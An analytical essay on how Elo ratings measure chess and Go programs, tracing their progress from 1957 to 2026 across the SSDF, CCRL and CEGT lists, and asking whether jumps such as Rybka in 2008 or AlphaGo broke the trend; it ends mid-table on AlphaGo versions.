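# Chess and Go ratings as precedents for the course of AI progress

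## How an Elo rating measures a machine's strength

Chess and Go programs have played rated games for decades, on scales devised for human players. Few other records of machine ability run as long or use one unit throughout. This makes them attractive for studying whether AI ability grows steadily or in jumps, whether it slows down around human level, and how much of the growth comes from faster computers. Part of the shape of the rating curves comes from the scale itself, so the numbers need some explanation first.

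The scale carries the name of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master who designed it for the United States Chess Federation. The federation adopted it in 1960, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) followed in 1970. Elo had no way to read skill off a list of moves, so he inferred it from results. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reduces the system to a single axiom: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given share of the points over a series of games. A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss nothing. The average number of points per game that the ratings predict is the expected score, E. For a player rated D points above the opponent, the usual formula is

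E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When two players are equally rated, the rating difference D is zero and the expected score E is one half. A gap of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.64, a gap of 200 just under 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. At 800 points, the stronger player is expected to score 99% of the points. The curve flattens as the gap grows, so lopsided matches provide little information. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which publishes one of the main rating lists for chess programs, regards matches between opponents more than 400 points apart as meaningless.

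An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it is not the same as the probability of winning. A player who scores 76 points in 100 games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn 48, and the formula treats the two cases alike. The distinction matters a good deal for top programs, which draw often, but little for club players.

A federation updates a player's rating by subtracting the points the formula predicted from the points the player scored, then multiplying the difference by a constant, K, and adding the result to the rating. With K at 10, the value for top players, someone with an expected score of 0.76 gains 2.4 rating points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat. Regan notes that players rated 200 points above their opponents score slightly under 75%, which is less than the formula predicts, though he still finds the system reasonably reliable for projections.

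### Steady on which axis?

The same information fits on a multiplying scale. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, set out the conversion. Give each player a strength γ = 10^(R/400), where R is the Elo rating. The expected score of player i against player j is then

E = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams or wines from paired comparisons. The model gives each player a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds, meaning the ratio in which they should divide the points. An Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, so adding a fixed number of Elo points multiplies strength by a fixed factor. A gap of 100 points makes the odds 1.78 to 1, 200 points 3.16 to 1, and 400 points 10 to 1.

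Suppose the best program gains 40 points every year. That is close to the average gain of chess programs between 1957 and 2019, which *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) puts at 37.6 points a year.

| Years elapsed | Elo gain | Strength relative to the first program | Expected score against the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.26 | 0.56 |
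| 5 | 200 | 3.16 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 400 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 800 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

The programs' progress is a straight line when plotted in Elo and an exponential, doubling about every three years, when plotted as strength. When the same progress is plotted as the score against the original program, the curve rises quickly for a decade and then goes almost flat. Someone who saw only that last graph might well conclude that progress had stopped. So a claim that progress in games was "steady" is incomplete without specifying the measure.

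An advantage of Elo as a default is that equal rating gaps predict equal scores anywhere on the scale. A program rated 1,540 should do as well against one rated 1,500 as a 3,040 program does against a 3,000 one. But the 40 points between 3,000 and 3,040 may be harder to gain than those between 1,500 and 1,540, and may be worth less.

The conversion also helps interpret graphs that plot ratings against an input such as computing power. Neumann and Gros show that if the rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in the input, strength grows as the input raised to the power c/400. If c is 400, strength is proportional to the input, and a player with twice its opponent's input should take two thirds of the points. That share falls to about 59% if c is 200, because strength is then proportional to the square root of the input.

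### Pools, zeros and anchors

The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player on a list changes no predictions. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and whoever compiles a list has to choose one. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that pits artifacts built by AI models against one another, sets the average rating in each fit to 1,000. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) had a better option because it used Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. An existing program plays Hex perfectly on boards up to nine cells wide, so Jones set perfect play at zero and every other rating measured the distance from it. Nobody has a perfect chess or Go player to use in this way.

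Games against rated people have anchored the ratings of chess programs. The SSDF explained in the mid-1990s that if computers play only each other, their ratings are valid only among those computers. Its members therefore played several hundred games between computers and humans in serious tournaments and used the results to set the level of the whole list. The list followed the Swedish rating scale, and the SSDF estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher for the same strength of play.

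An anchor of this kind can become inaccurate over time. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records seven downward corrections to the level of the list between 1985 and 2000, ranging from about 3 points to 100. The last lowered every program's rating by 100 points because the ratings at the top of the list were too high compared with those of human players. The programs had not become weaker, and the gaps between them did not change, but a graph that ignored the correction would show a loss of two and a half years' progress at 40 points a year. Seven downward corrections are at least consistent with the idea that rating gaps between programs look larger when the programs play each other than when they play people.

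The anchor also gets harder to check as programs improve. The SSDF was already finding it difficult to arrange meaningful games against humans in 1995. Regan estimates that the notable human–computer games played under standard tournament conditions over 40 years number in the low hundreds. Beyond human level, a rating depends on a chain of results in which today's program beats last year's, which beat an older one, which once played people. Jones points out that the Elo system assumes transitivity, meaning that players can be placed in a single ranking by strength. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ranking, so Elo ratings are useless for predicting its results. Chess is nowhere near that extreme, but a program can do unusually well against one particular rival. This is partly why the SSDF tries to test each program against many different opponents, including old ones.

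Ratings are also subject to sampling error. In 1989 the SSDF rated a chess computer called Mephisto Polgar at 2,057 after 94 games, with a margin of 57 points either way. After 1,693 games the rating was 1,973, with a margin of 17. The first estimate was 84 points too high, which is about two years of progress at the pace in the table. A new entry at the top of a list is therefore weak evidence of a leap if it has played only a few games.

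### How programs choose a move

Most of the later rating gains came from changes to two components. Search looks ahead through possible moves and replies. An evaluation function estimates how good the positions are where the search has to stop before the outcome is known.

The classic chess evaluation is a weighted sum of features. By Regan's account, a pawn counts 100 units, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for features such as mobility and king safety. These evaluations track results quite well. Regan ran the chess program Stockfish over positions from human games and compared its evaluations with the share of points the players later scored. The relation followed almost exactly the same S-shaped curve as the Elo formula. The curve was steeper for players rated in the 2600s than for those in the 1600s, which means that stronger players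 more often convert a given advantage.

Search works backward from the evaluations, using a method called minimax. The program passes values up the tree of positions, assuming that it will pick the move with the highest value and that its opponent will pick the reply that leaves the program with the lowest. The difficulty is the size of the tree. With w possible moves at each ply (one move by one side), there are w^d positions to evaluate at depth d. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a game with 10 moves per ply, in which looking four plies ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes 1,000,000. Chess typically offers 30 to 40 moves per ply. At 35, there are 1.5 million positions at four plies and about 1.8 billion at six.

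Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip much of its search without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that one move is worth 3, and then finds a reply to a second move that limits its value to 2. The opponent can always choose that reply, so the second move can't be worth more than 2, and the program drops it without examining the other replies. How much the program skips depends on how early it tries good moves. Plaat (2020) calculates in *Learning to Play* that, in the ideal case, it needs to examine only about 1,000 of a tree's 1,000,000 end positions. Because this is the square root of the total, the program can search twice as deep with the same amount of work.

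In chess, according to Regan, each extra ply multiplies the computing needed by 30 or 40, but good pruning reduces that multiplier to about 6. Programmers later pushed it below 2 by searching unpromising moves less deeply, at the risk of occasionally missing something. A computer 36 times faster looks two plies further ahead if the multiplier is 6, and a little over five if it is 2. Either way, each extra ply multiplies the computing needed, so if each ply adds a similar number of rating points, Elo will rise in a straight line as computing grows exponentially.

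This approach worked poorly in Go. After one move by each side there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, and nobody managed to write a fast, good evaluation function for Go. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, got around both problems by sampling. The program follows the tree down from the current position, favoring moves that have scored well so far but sometimes choosing moves it has hardly tried. At the edge of the tree it adds a new position and estimates its value, originally by playing the game out to the end with quick, largely random moves. It then updates the average result of every move along the path and repeats the process thousands of times. Plaat, one of a generation of researchers brought up on minimax, recalls that leaving moves out on purpose seemed odd. The method still worked much better in Go than the earlier approach.

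The next step replaced the random playouts with a neural network, a large adjustable function that takes in a position and returns promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. AlphaZero, an algorithm from the company DeepMind, trains such a network without any human games. As Jones describes the process, the network starts with random settings. A tree search guided by the network plays better than the network alone, so the program uses the search to play games against itself, then adjusts the network to imitate the search's choices and predict the games' results. The improved network strengthens the search, which generates better games to learn from.

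### Computing before the game and during it

Programs of this kind use compute both in training and in play. The developer uses training compute to set the network's parameters beforehand. The program uses playing compute to choose its moves during a game, and the amount depends on the hardware and the time allowed. Playing compute is often measured in nodes per move, where a node is one position examined in the search. However, node counts are a poor way to compare programs with different designs. Thompson and colleagues observe that AlphaZero puts more of its effort into evaluating positions than into searching deeply, so each of its nodes takes more compute.

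A published rating always applies to a program running with a particular amount of compute during play. The SSDF's entries also name the machine, as in Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium, and its main list counts only games at 40 moves in two hours. The entries leave out training compute. That omission is large for self-play programs but was small for older ones, even though their programmers also used computers to tune the weights in the evaluation. Neumann and Gros estimate the training compute of their AlphaZero agents by multiplying the number of training steps, the new positions needed for each step, the number of search simulations per move and the compute needed to run the network once. Nearly all of this compute goes into playing the practice games rather than adjusting the network.

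A developer can to some extent trade training compute for playing compute, and vice versa. On a nine-by-nine Hex board, Jones found that ten times more training compute let an agent keep the same rating with about 15 times less search per move. This complicates any attempt to separate the contributions of hardware and software. The usual test for software progress holds playing compute fixed and measures how much stronger a newer program is, so it credits the entire benefit of a large training run to software.

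### Measuring a jump in years

Judging whether a particular program broke the trend requires a unit for measuring jumps. AI Impacts, a research group, has searched the history of technology for sudden advances, in areas from ship size to explosives. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. A discontinuity of between 10 and 100 years is moderate, and one of 100 years or more is large.

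Suppose the best program in some game was rated 2,000 and ten years later the best was rated 2,400, a pace of 40 points a year. Two years after that, a program appears with a rating of 3,000. The gain of 600 points would have taken 15 years at the old pace. It took two, so the discontinuity is 13 years.

The same gain makes a larger discontinuity if earlier progress was slower. If ratings had been rising by only 10 points a year, the 600 points would have made a discontinuity of 58 years. The result also depends on the scale. If we convert the invented ratings to Bradley–Terry strength and draw a straight line through the first two, the 13 years become about 338. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* fits either a line or an exponential, depending on how the past data curve, and an exponential fitted to strength gives 13 years again. Researchers still have to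 judge which curve to use and whether the earlier points form a clear trend. AI Impacts requires such a trend before it calls a discontinuity robust, and the two points in the invented case would hardly qualify.

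## What the chess ratings show from 1957 to 2026

No single rating list covers the whole history of computer chess. The first program able to play a complete game dates from 1957, the SSDF list began in 1984, and two other widely used lists started in 2005. A long-run graph of chess progress therefore has to join several lists, each with its own computers, time limits and anchor. Most long-run estimates fall between 38 and 58 Elo points a year, and much of that spread comes from how people measured the programs.

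### Where the ratings come from

Early chess programs can be rated only from their games against people. Thompson and colleagues gathered such games for the years 1957 to 2006 from chess associations, research papers, books and databases. Their record starts with Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704, a mainframe computer. Ten years later, MacHack IV became the first program to play in a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. A rating based on so few games has a margin of error of roughly 250 points. By 2006 the best programs were stronger than any human, so from then on Thompson and colleagues used the World Computer Chess Championship, in which programs play only each other.

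The starting value is even less certain. The 1957 program is commonly rated at about 800, the level of a human beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) traces this number to a graph in *Robot*, a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who does not appear to give a source. Another graph, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950, seven years before any machine could play a full game. However, an error of 200 points in the starting value changes the average gain over 50 years by only 4 points a year.

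The SSDF has kept its rating list going longer than anyone else. It tests programs on ordinary computers and moves to faster ones every few years. The first entries ran on 2 MHz machines, and by the mid-2000s the standard was a 1.2 GHz Athlon. The SSDF added a 2.4 GHz quad-core machine in 2008, and by December 2019 its newest platform was a 3.6 GHz eight-core Ryzen (*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12*, 2019). Each side gets two hours for the first 40 moves and then an hour for every 20, much like in a human tournament. At the end of 2023 the list contained 164,540 games by 440 computers (Sandin, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, 2023).

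A group of testers produces the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) using their own computers. The standard for the main list is 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K, a processor from 2013. Testers with a different machine run Stockfish 10 to compare its speed with the reference, then adjust the clock, so programs on a computer twice as fast get half the time. The standard used to be 40 moves in 40 minutes on an older AMD processor. CCRL (2014) equated that to about 20 minutes on an i7, so the change of reference machine probably did not alter the computing per move very much.

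When the SSDF buys a faster computer, the top ratings on its list reflect better hardware as well as better programs. CCRL holds playing compute roughly constant, so a program released in 2026 plays as though it were running on a 2013 processor. Gains on the CCRL list therefore come almost entirely from software progress.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, a third group, Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), also began testing in 2005. One of its lists gives engines four minutes for 40 moves. Another, which CEGT (2020) introduced, gives them 25 minutes plus 8 seconds per move on a single processor core, with no adjustment for the speed of the machine.

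The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) gives programs far more hardware than the rating lists do. In 2019 it used a server with 44 processor cores and a second machine whose graphics processors ran the neural-network programs. Time limits vary by season and division. TCEC results are good evidence of which program is strongest in a given year, but the changing conditions make them a poor basis for estimating how fast programs improve.

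### The average gain per year

Coles calculated in 1994 that the best program had gained roughly 40 points a year since 1960. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found a gain of about 50 points a year over four decades. The clearest support for that figure comes from the SSDF's year-end program ratings, where the top rating rose fairly smoothly by 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 37.6 points a year over a longer period, from 1957 to 2019.

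The difference between 37.6 and 50 points a year adds up to almost 770 points over 62 years, which is more than the gap between an average club player and a professional. The estimates differ partly because they track different programs. The year-end figures follow only the leader of one list, while Thompson and colleagues fitted a line through 31 programs from various sources. The periods also differ, and progress may have been somewhat faster after the mid-1980s than before, though anchors could account for some of that apparent speedup. A single correction of 100 points, like the one the SSDF made in 2000, changes a slope over 22 years by 4.5 points a year.

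Chess programs gained about 40 to 50 rating points a year for six decades, an estimate that is safer than any one of these figures.

### The jump of 2008

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* checks the Elo ratings of the SSDF's year-end leaders from 1984 to 2018 for discontinuities, using a linear trend. It reports no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Progress was otherwise very regular, but a jump in 2008 equaled about four years of progress.

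Ten years is a high threshold for chess because, at 50 points a year, a program would have to arrive 500 points above trend, enough to score about 95% against a program on trend. No program on the list came close. A 250-point leap would have astonished people who followed computer chess, but it would count as ordinary progress under this test. Year-end figures also leave out some of the unevenness within years. Grace found that a 2003 graph by the statistician Jeff Sonas, apparently drawn from older SSDF data, looked a little bumpier than the year-end series.

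The 2008 jump shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a jump in the ratings. The SSDF had been running every program on the 1.2 GHz Athlon. Late that year it began testing some of them on a new quad-core computer, which had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores, and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list. From the SSDF ratings alone, nobody could tell whether the computer or the program caused the jump.

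Grace used the other lists to separate the effect of the hardware from that of the program. CCRL and CEGT did not change their hardware, but their top ratings also jumped when the new Rybka arrived, so a large part of the SSDF's jump must have come from the program. Hardware explains the rest. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points when the new computer was introduced, which is roughly how much the SSDF's jump exceeded those on the other lists.

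The 120 points are also plausible given the new machine's hardware. Grace estimated from CCRL's ratings of different Rybka versions that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points and that moving to a 64-bit system adds about 30. The SSDF had doubled the number of cores twice, which would add 60 to 120 points. Together with the 64-bit system, that makes 90 to 150 points before counting the faster clock, so little of the gain is left to attribute to processor speed.

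At 50 points a year, a four-year discontinuity is about 200 points above trend. If the new computer accounted for 120 of those points, Rybka accounted for about 80, or a little over a year and a half of progress at the trend rate. This division is rough because the long-run trend already includes earlier hardware upgrades, but it suggests that more than half of the largest jump in the SSDF record reflects when the association changed computers. Faster machines had been coming onto the market every year, and the SSDF list incorporated several years of that improvement at once.

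The Rybka improvement was still real. For the period from 2006 to 2013, the archived CCRL lists that Grace examined show two large jumps, in 2006 and 2008, both from new versions of Rybka. Twelve other changes at the top of the list are barely visible.

After the jump, progress seemed to stop. Between 2009 and 2012 the top SSDF rating fell about as often as it rose, and Grace, writing in 2013, saw no recent progress in the lists. Over a slightly longer period, the jump and the stagnation nearly cancel out, leaving an average closer to a steady trend. On CCRL's list, with the same number of processors, the best program of 2013 was 256 points above the best of early 2006, an average gain of about 37 points a year. The SSDF's top rating later rose again and was 3,558 by July 2020, well above any rating on the list when Grace wrote.

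### How measurement bends the line

Some rating changes don't reflect changes in playing strength. At the start of 2012, the top ratings on CEGT's list fell by around 200 points. Grace points out that this can't have been a real loss of strength, because every program available in December was still available in January. All the leading programs fell together, so the likely cause is a change in method. Comparing only the first and last ratings in CEGT's records from 2006 to 2012 would badly distort the slope, because a 200-point drop lowers the average yearly gain over six years by about 33 points.

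CCRL's archived ratings also fluctuated near the end of that period. Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, told Grace that the most likely reason was the group's experiments with its rating method. Even one setting can change the level of a whole list. In a November 2009 post, a CEGT tester apologized that a wrong starting value had shifted every program's rating by one point (CEGT, 2009).

A bigger change came after 2022, when CCRL recalculated all its lists with a different setting in Bayeselo, the program that turns results into ratings (CCRL, 2023). Bayeselo had used default values for the advantage of playing White and the frequency of draws. It now estimates both from the games, which spread the ratings further apart. Subtracting an old CCRL rating from a current one would therefore count part of that wider spread as progress.

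The Stockfish team tests each new version against previous ones, and these tests show much larger gains than independent rating lists do. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the two measures for versions 3 and 13, which appeared about eight years apart. The team's tests show a gain of 631 points, or 79 a year, while CCRL's list shows a gain of 379, or 47 a year.

The contrast can be even larger for a single version. In 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network to its evaluation function. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) relayed an estimate from internal tests that it was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11. On CCRL's May 2022 list, the two versions are 42 points apart on one processor and 37 on four.

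Tests that pit a new version of a program against an old one probably overstate its improvement because the two versions share most of their code. The new version keeps nearly all of the old one's chess knowledge and corrects some of its mistakes, so it can exploit the same weaknesses in game after game. An improvement helps less against other programs, which have different weaknesses. These self-tests are still useful to developers, who mainly need to know whether a change helped, but adding up the gains from a decade of release announcements gives a long-run trend that is far too steep.

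### Stockfish from its first version to 2026

Stockfish provides a cleaner test because CCRL has rated nearly every version since the first, which appeared in November 2008. A list published on a single day puts old and new versions on the same scale, so there is no need to join records. The best such list, in Banks (2022), *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15*, draws on almost 1.4 million games by 3,092 programs. The following ratings are for one processor.

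| Version | Released | CCRL rating, May 2022 | Gain per year since the row above, to the nearest 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | November 2008 | 2,746 | – |
| 1.7.1 | April 2010 | 3,007 | 185 |
| 3 | April 2013 | 3,093 | 30 |
| 8 | November 2016 | 3,299 | 60 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3,430 | 40 |
| 15 | April 2022 | 3,528 | 45 |

Stockfish gained 782 points between its first version and Stockfish 15, in just under 13 and a half years, or 58 points a year. The margins of error on the two ratings, 31 and 16 points, could change that rate by no more than 2 or 3 points a year. A switch from 32-bit to 64-bit software may account for another 2 points a year, since later 64-bit versions rated 15 to 37 points higher than their 32-bit equivalents.

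This is faster than any of the long-run estimates, even though CCRL gives new programs no benefit from faster computers. The first 17 months explain much of the difference. Stockfish started well behind Rybka, and a newcomer can gain quickly by adopting techniques that stronger programs already use. From April 2010 to April 2022, Stockfish gained 521 points, or 43 a year, which is well within the usual range. Its overall slope tracks a single program, including the period when it was catching up, so it overstates how fast the best available program was improving.

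The measured gain also depends on the number of processors. In CCRL's four-processor ratings, which start with version 1.4, Stockfish gained 594 points by version 15, or about 46 a year. On one processor, it gained 680 points between the same versions, or 53 a year. Between versions 13 and 15, it gained 28 points on one processor and 3 on four. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), a Swedish list, rates both versions at 3,574. Frequent draws between the strongest programs keep their ratings close, especially with powerful hardware and long time limits.

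*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) gives Stockfish's rating in CCRL's main list as 3,652 by April 19, 2026. The first version was rated 2,746, but the two ratings are not directly comparable because CCRL changed its calculation after 2022, which widened the scale. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) takes its ratings from separate references, with 2,747 for the original Stockfish and 3,692 for Stockfish 18. That gap of 945 points works out to about 55 a year, but an unknown part of it comes from the wider scale.

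Other CCRL lists would give different answers again. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4,093 for Fischer random chess, in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions. On the group's list for Chess324, which uses a more limited shuffle, the program is rated 3,829. The 264-point difference would equal five or six years of progress on either list, but it comes from differences in the games, opponents and anchors.

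Stockfish has kept improving since 2022, according to its developers' tests. They measured gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, up to 46 each for Stockfish 17 and 18, and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, each over the version before. The total is at most 186 points in about four and a half years, or 42 a year. If self-testing inflated these gains as much as it did between versions 3 and 13, they would equal about 110 points on an independent list, or 25 a year. That conversion is crude, since the inflation was evidently much larger for version 12, but it makes a return to the pace of the early 2010s seem unlikely, at least on lists that use ordinary opening positions.

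### From beginner to champion

Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in May 2014. An average player is rated about 1,500, and professional level starts around 2,200. If Moravec's figure is right, the first programs that could play at all were at the bottom of this range. Two decades later, programs were still no threat to a strong player. David Levy, a chess master who played well-known matches against computers, saw no point in a formal challenge match until 1977, when the program CHESS 4.5 began to do well.

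In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The machine had 480 specialized chess processors and could examine 200 million positions per second. Its victory showed that a computer could win a match against the best human player under tournament conditions, but it is less certain that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Its 58% score corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, and six games are too few to establish a lead of that size. Deep Blue won the last game, and if Kasparov had won it, he would have won the match by the same score.

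The SSDF record excludes Deep Blue because it covers only programs on standard computers, which were much weaker than Deep Blue in the 1990s. Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest of the period, was rated only 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Programs on the SSDF list did not pass the human record until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902. The highest human rating was then still Kasparov's 2,851. IBM's special hardware had allowed Deep Blue to compete with the champion about nine years earlier.

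AI Impacts takes the 2006 rating as the crossing point, so it estimates that chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. Counting from Bernstein's program to the Deep Blue match gives 40 years. The choice of endpoint also changes the average rate of improvement. Starting from Moravec's value, programs gained an average of 43 points a year up to Rybka's rating, or 50 a year up to Deep Blue's if it played at about 2,800, close to Kasparov's rating in 1997. The two most common estimates of progress in chess differ by about the same amount.

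The 2006 date depends on the SSDF's anchor. Without the 100-point reduction of 2000, programs on the list would have passed the human record about two years sooner. Only an error of several hundred points would shorten the crossing to less than four decades.

The programs' improvement did not slow once they had passed the best humans. The top rating on the SSDF list rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year, including the effect of a hardware change in 2008. Over the next three and a half years it rose only 28 points, to 3,586 at the end of 2023, when the leader was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero.

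## Go ratings and whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Go programs improved much less evenly than chess programs. Early in 2015, the best of them still needed a head start of three or four stones against top-ranked professionals. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo won a match without a head start against one of the strongest players in the world. People who expect sudden jumps in AI ability often cite this result, but so do people who expect gradual progress, who see it as a case of ability following investment. The size of the jump depends partly on how one converts Go ranks into ratings.

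### Ranks, stones and Elo

Go players had ranks long before they had Elo ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) describes ranks that run from 30 kyu for a beginner, through 7 dan for a strong amateur, to at least 9 dan for a professional. Kyu numbers fall as a player improves and dan numbers rise, so 1 dan comes directly above 1 kyu. Professionals have their own dan scale, with ranks that are closer together.

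Amateur ranks correspond to handicaps. The weaker player takes Black and places several stones on the board before White's first move, one for each rank of difference. With four stones, a 3-kyu player should have an even chance against a 2-dan player.

Nick Wedd of computer-go.info kept a list of matches between people and programs and used the handicaps to put the results on one scale. The site's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts a professional rank as a third of a stone, a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur, and a handicap of n stones as n − ½ ranks. In 1997, three trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan each gave the program HandTalk 11 stones. One won and two lost, so the handicap was about right. Subtracting 10½ ranks from 6 dan puts HandTalk at about 6 kyu.

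The conversion from ranks to Elo is less settled. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) equates one amateur dan on KGS, an online server where people and programs play each other, with about 230 Elo points, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning. (White usually receives 7½ extra points for moving second, which rules out draws, so the expected score equals the chance of winning.) Ranks are much closer together in European ratings. Wedd's list shows a 6-dan player rated 2,547 and a 3-dan player rated 2,206, or about 114 points per rank.

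Silver and colleagues found values in between. They gave three older programs a four-stone handicap against AlphaGo, which was worth three free moves under their rules. The programs' ratings rose by 458, 525 and 597 points, or 150 to 200 points per free move. The strongest of the three gained the most, so a stone may be worth more Elo points at higher levels of play.

### About one stone a year

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, but its strength is unknown. Early programs seldom entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. Grace collected informed guesses, which suggest that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. David Fotland, who wrote the Go program The Many Faces of Go and supplied some of those guesses, warns that the early data are poor.

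The Ing Foundation in Taiwan produced better evidence. It held a computer Go tournament every year from 1985 to 2000, and in most years the winner then played three young humans, usually trainee professionals in their early teens. A program that beat two of the three at a set handicap won a prize, and the foundation then offered a larger prize at a smaller handicap. The program Goliath won at 17 stones in 1991. HandTalk won at 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and at 11 in 1997. Programs then lost all nine games they played at nine stones between 1998 and 2000. No program came close to winning a best-of-seven match without a handicap, which carried the top prize of 40 million Taiwanese dollars (well over a million US dollars).

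The programs gained six stones in six years, or in nine years counting the three years of failure at the end. Grace describes the pace as a little under one stone a year, with jumps. The opponents also varied, from a 9-year-old and two 10-year-old champions in 1995 to teenagers in other years.

People who practiced against a program could do much better than their rank suggested. Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, studied HandTalk's weaknesses and beat it in 1998 after giving it a handicap of at least 17 stones. Two much stronger players had lost to it in 1995 when they gave it 13. Wedd thinks such practice can be worth nine stones or more, which is nine years of progress at one stone a year. He considers the effect of practice a smaller problem after 2008, when the leading programs all chose their moves partly by random sampling and no longer reliably repeated their mistakes.

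According to Wedd, faster computers had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Without a good evaluation function, the programs gained little from searching more deeply. In 2005, The Many Faces of Go beat a 13-year-old of about 6 dan after receiving a 15-stone handicap, which was no better than HandTalk's results ten years earlier.

Monte Carlo tree search ended this stagnation. Rémi Coulom, the author of the program Crazy Stone, published an early version in 2006. In September of that year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, a rule for choosing which move to sample next. The program picks the move with the highest value of

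average result + c √(ln N / n)

where N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried the move, and c is a constant. The square-root term is large for moves that the search has hardly tried and shrinks as it tries them more often. With enough samples, the search converges on perfect play. More usefully in practice, many processors can share the sampling, so programmers could again turn hardware into strength.

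Go programs soon needed smaller handicaps to beat professionals. In August 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer with 800 nodes of four cores each, beat an 8-dan professional with nine stones. In March 2012 Zen, running on 22 cores, beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, first with five stones and then with four. Programs had improved by five stones in about three and a half years, even though the later one used far less hardware. According to *Computer Go*, the first programs to hold low dan ranks on KGS appeared in 2009, and Zen reached 5 dan there in 2011 on a 26-core machine. Grace found that Zen's KGS rating rose by close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013. From all the evidence, Grace estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades.

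Progress then slowed. Crazy Stone beat 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap in 2013 and 2014, but lost to another, Cho Chikun, with three stones in March 2015. The highest KGS rank that Silver and colleagues list for either Zen or Crazy Stone is 6 dan, only one rank above Zen's level in 2011. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) also reports a slowdown in the best ranks on KGS.

Go programs showed signs of a new acceleration before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Programmers began considering deep neural networks for Go in late 2014. According to Brundage, a program by two Facebook researchers rose two or three ranks in a few months to a solid 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because of neural networks.

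### AlphaGo's versions and matches

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of network. A policy network suggested promising moves, so the search could ignore most of the others. DeepMind first trained this network on about 30 million positions from KGS games, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. It was trained on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game the program had played against itself. During a game, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end.

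Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, played AlphaGo in October 2015 and lost all five formal games. No program had previously beaten a professional in an even game on a full-sized board. He also played five faster, informal games and won two, which press reports often left out. Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, lost to AlphaGo 4–1 in March 2016. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 in May 2017.

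The ratings in the table come from DeepMind's second Nature paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The hardware details come from *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), except the number of CPUs for AlphaGo Fan, which comes from the 2016 paper. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for running neural networks.

| Version | Best-known result | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
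|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
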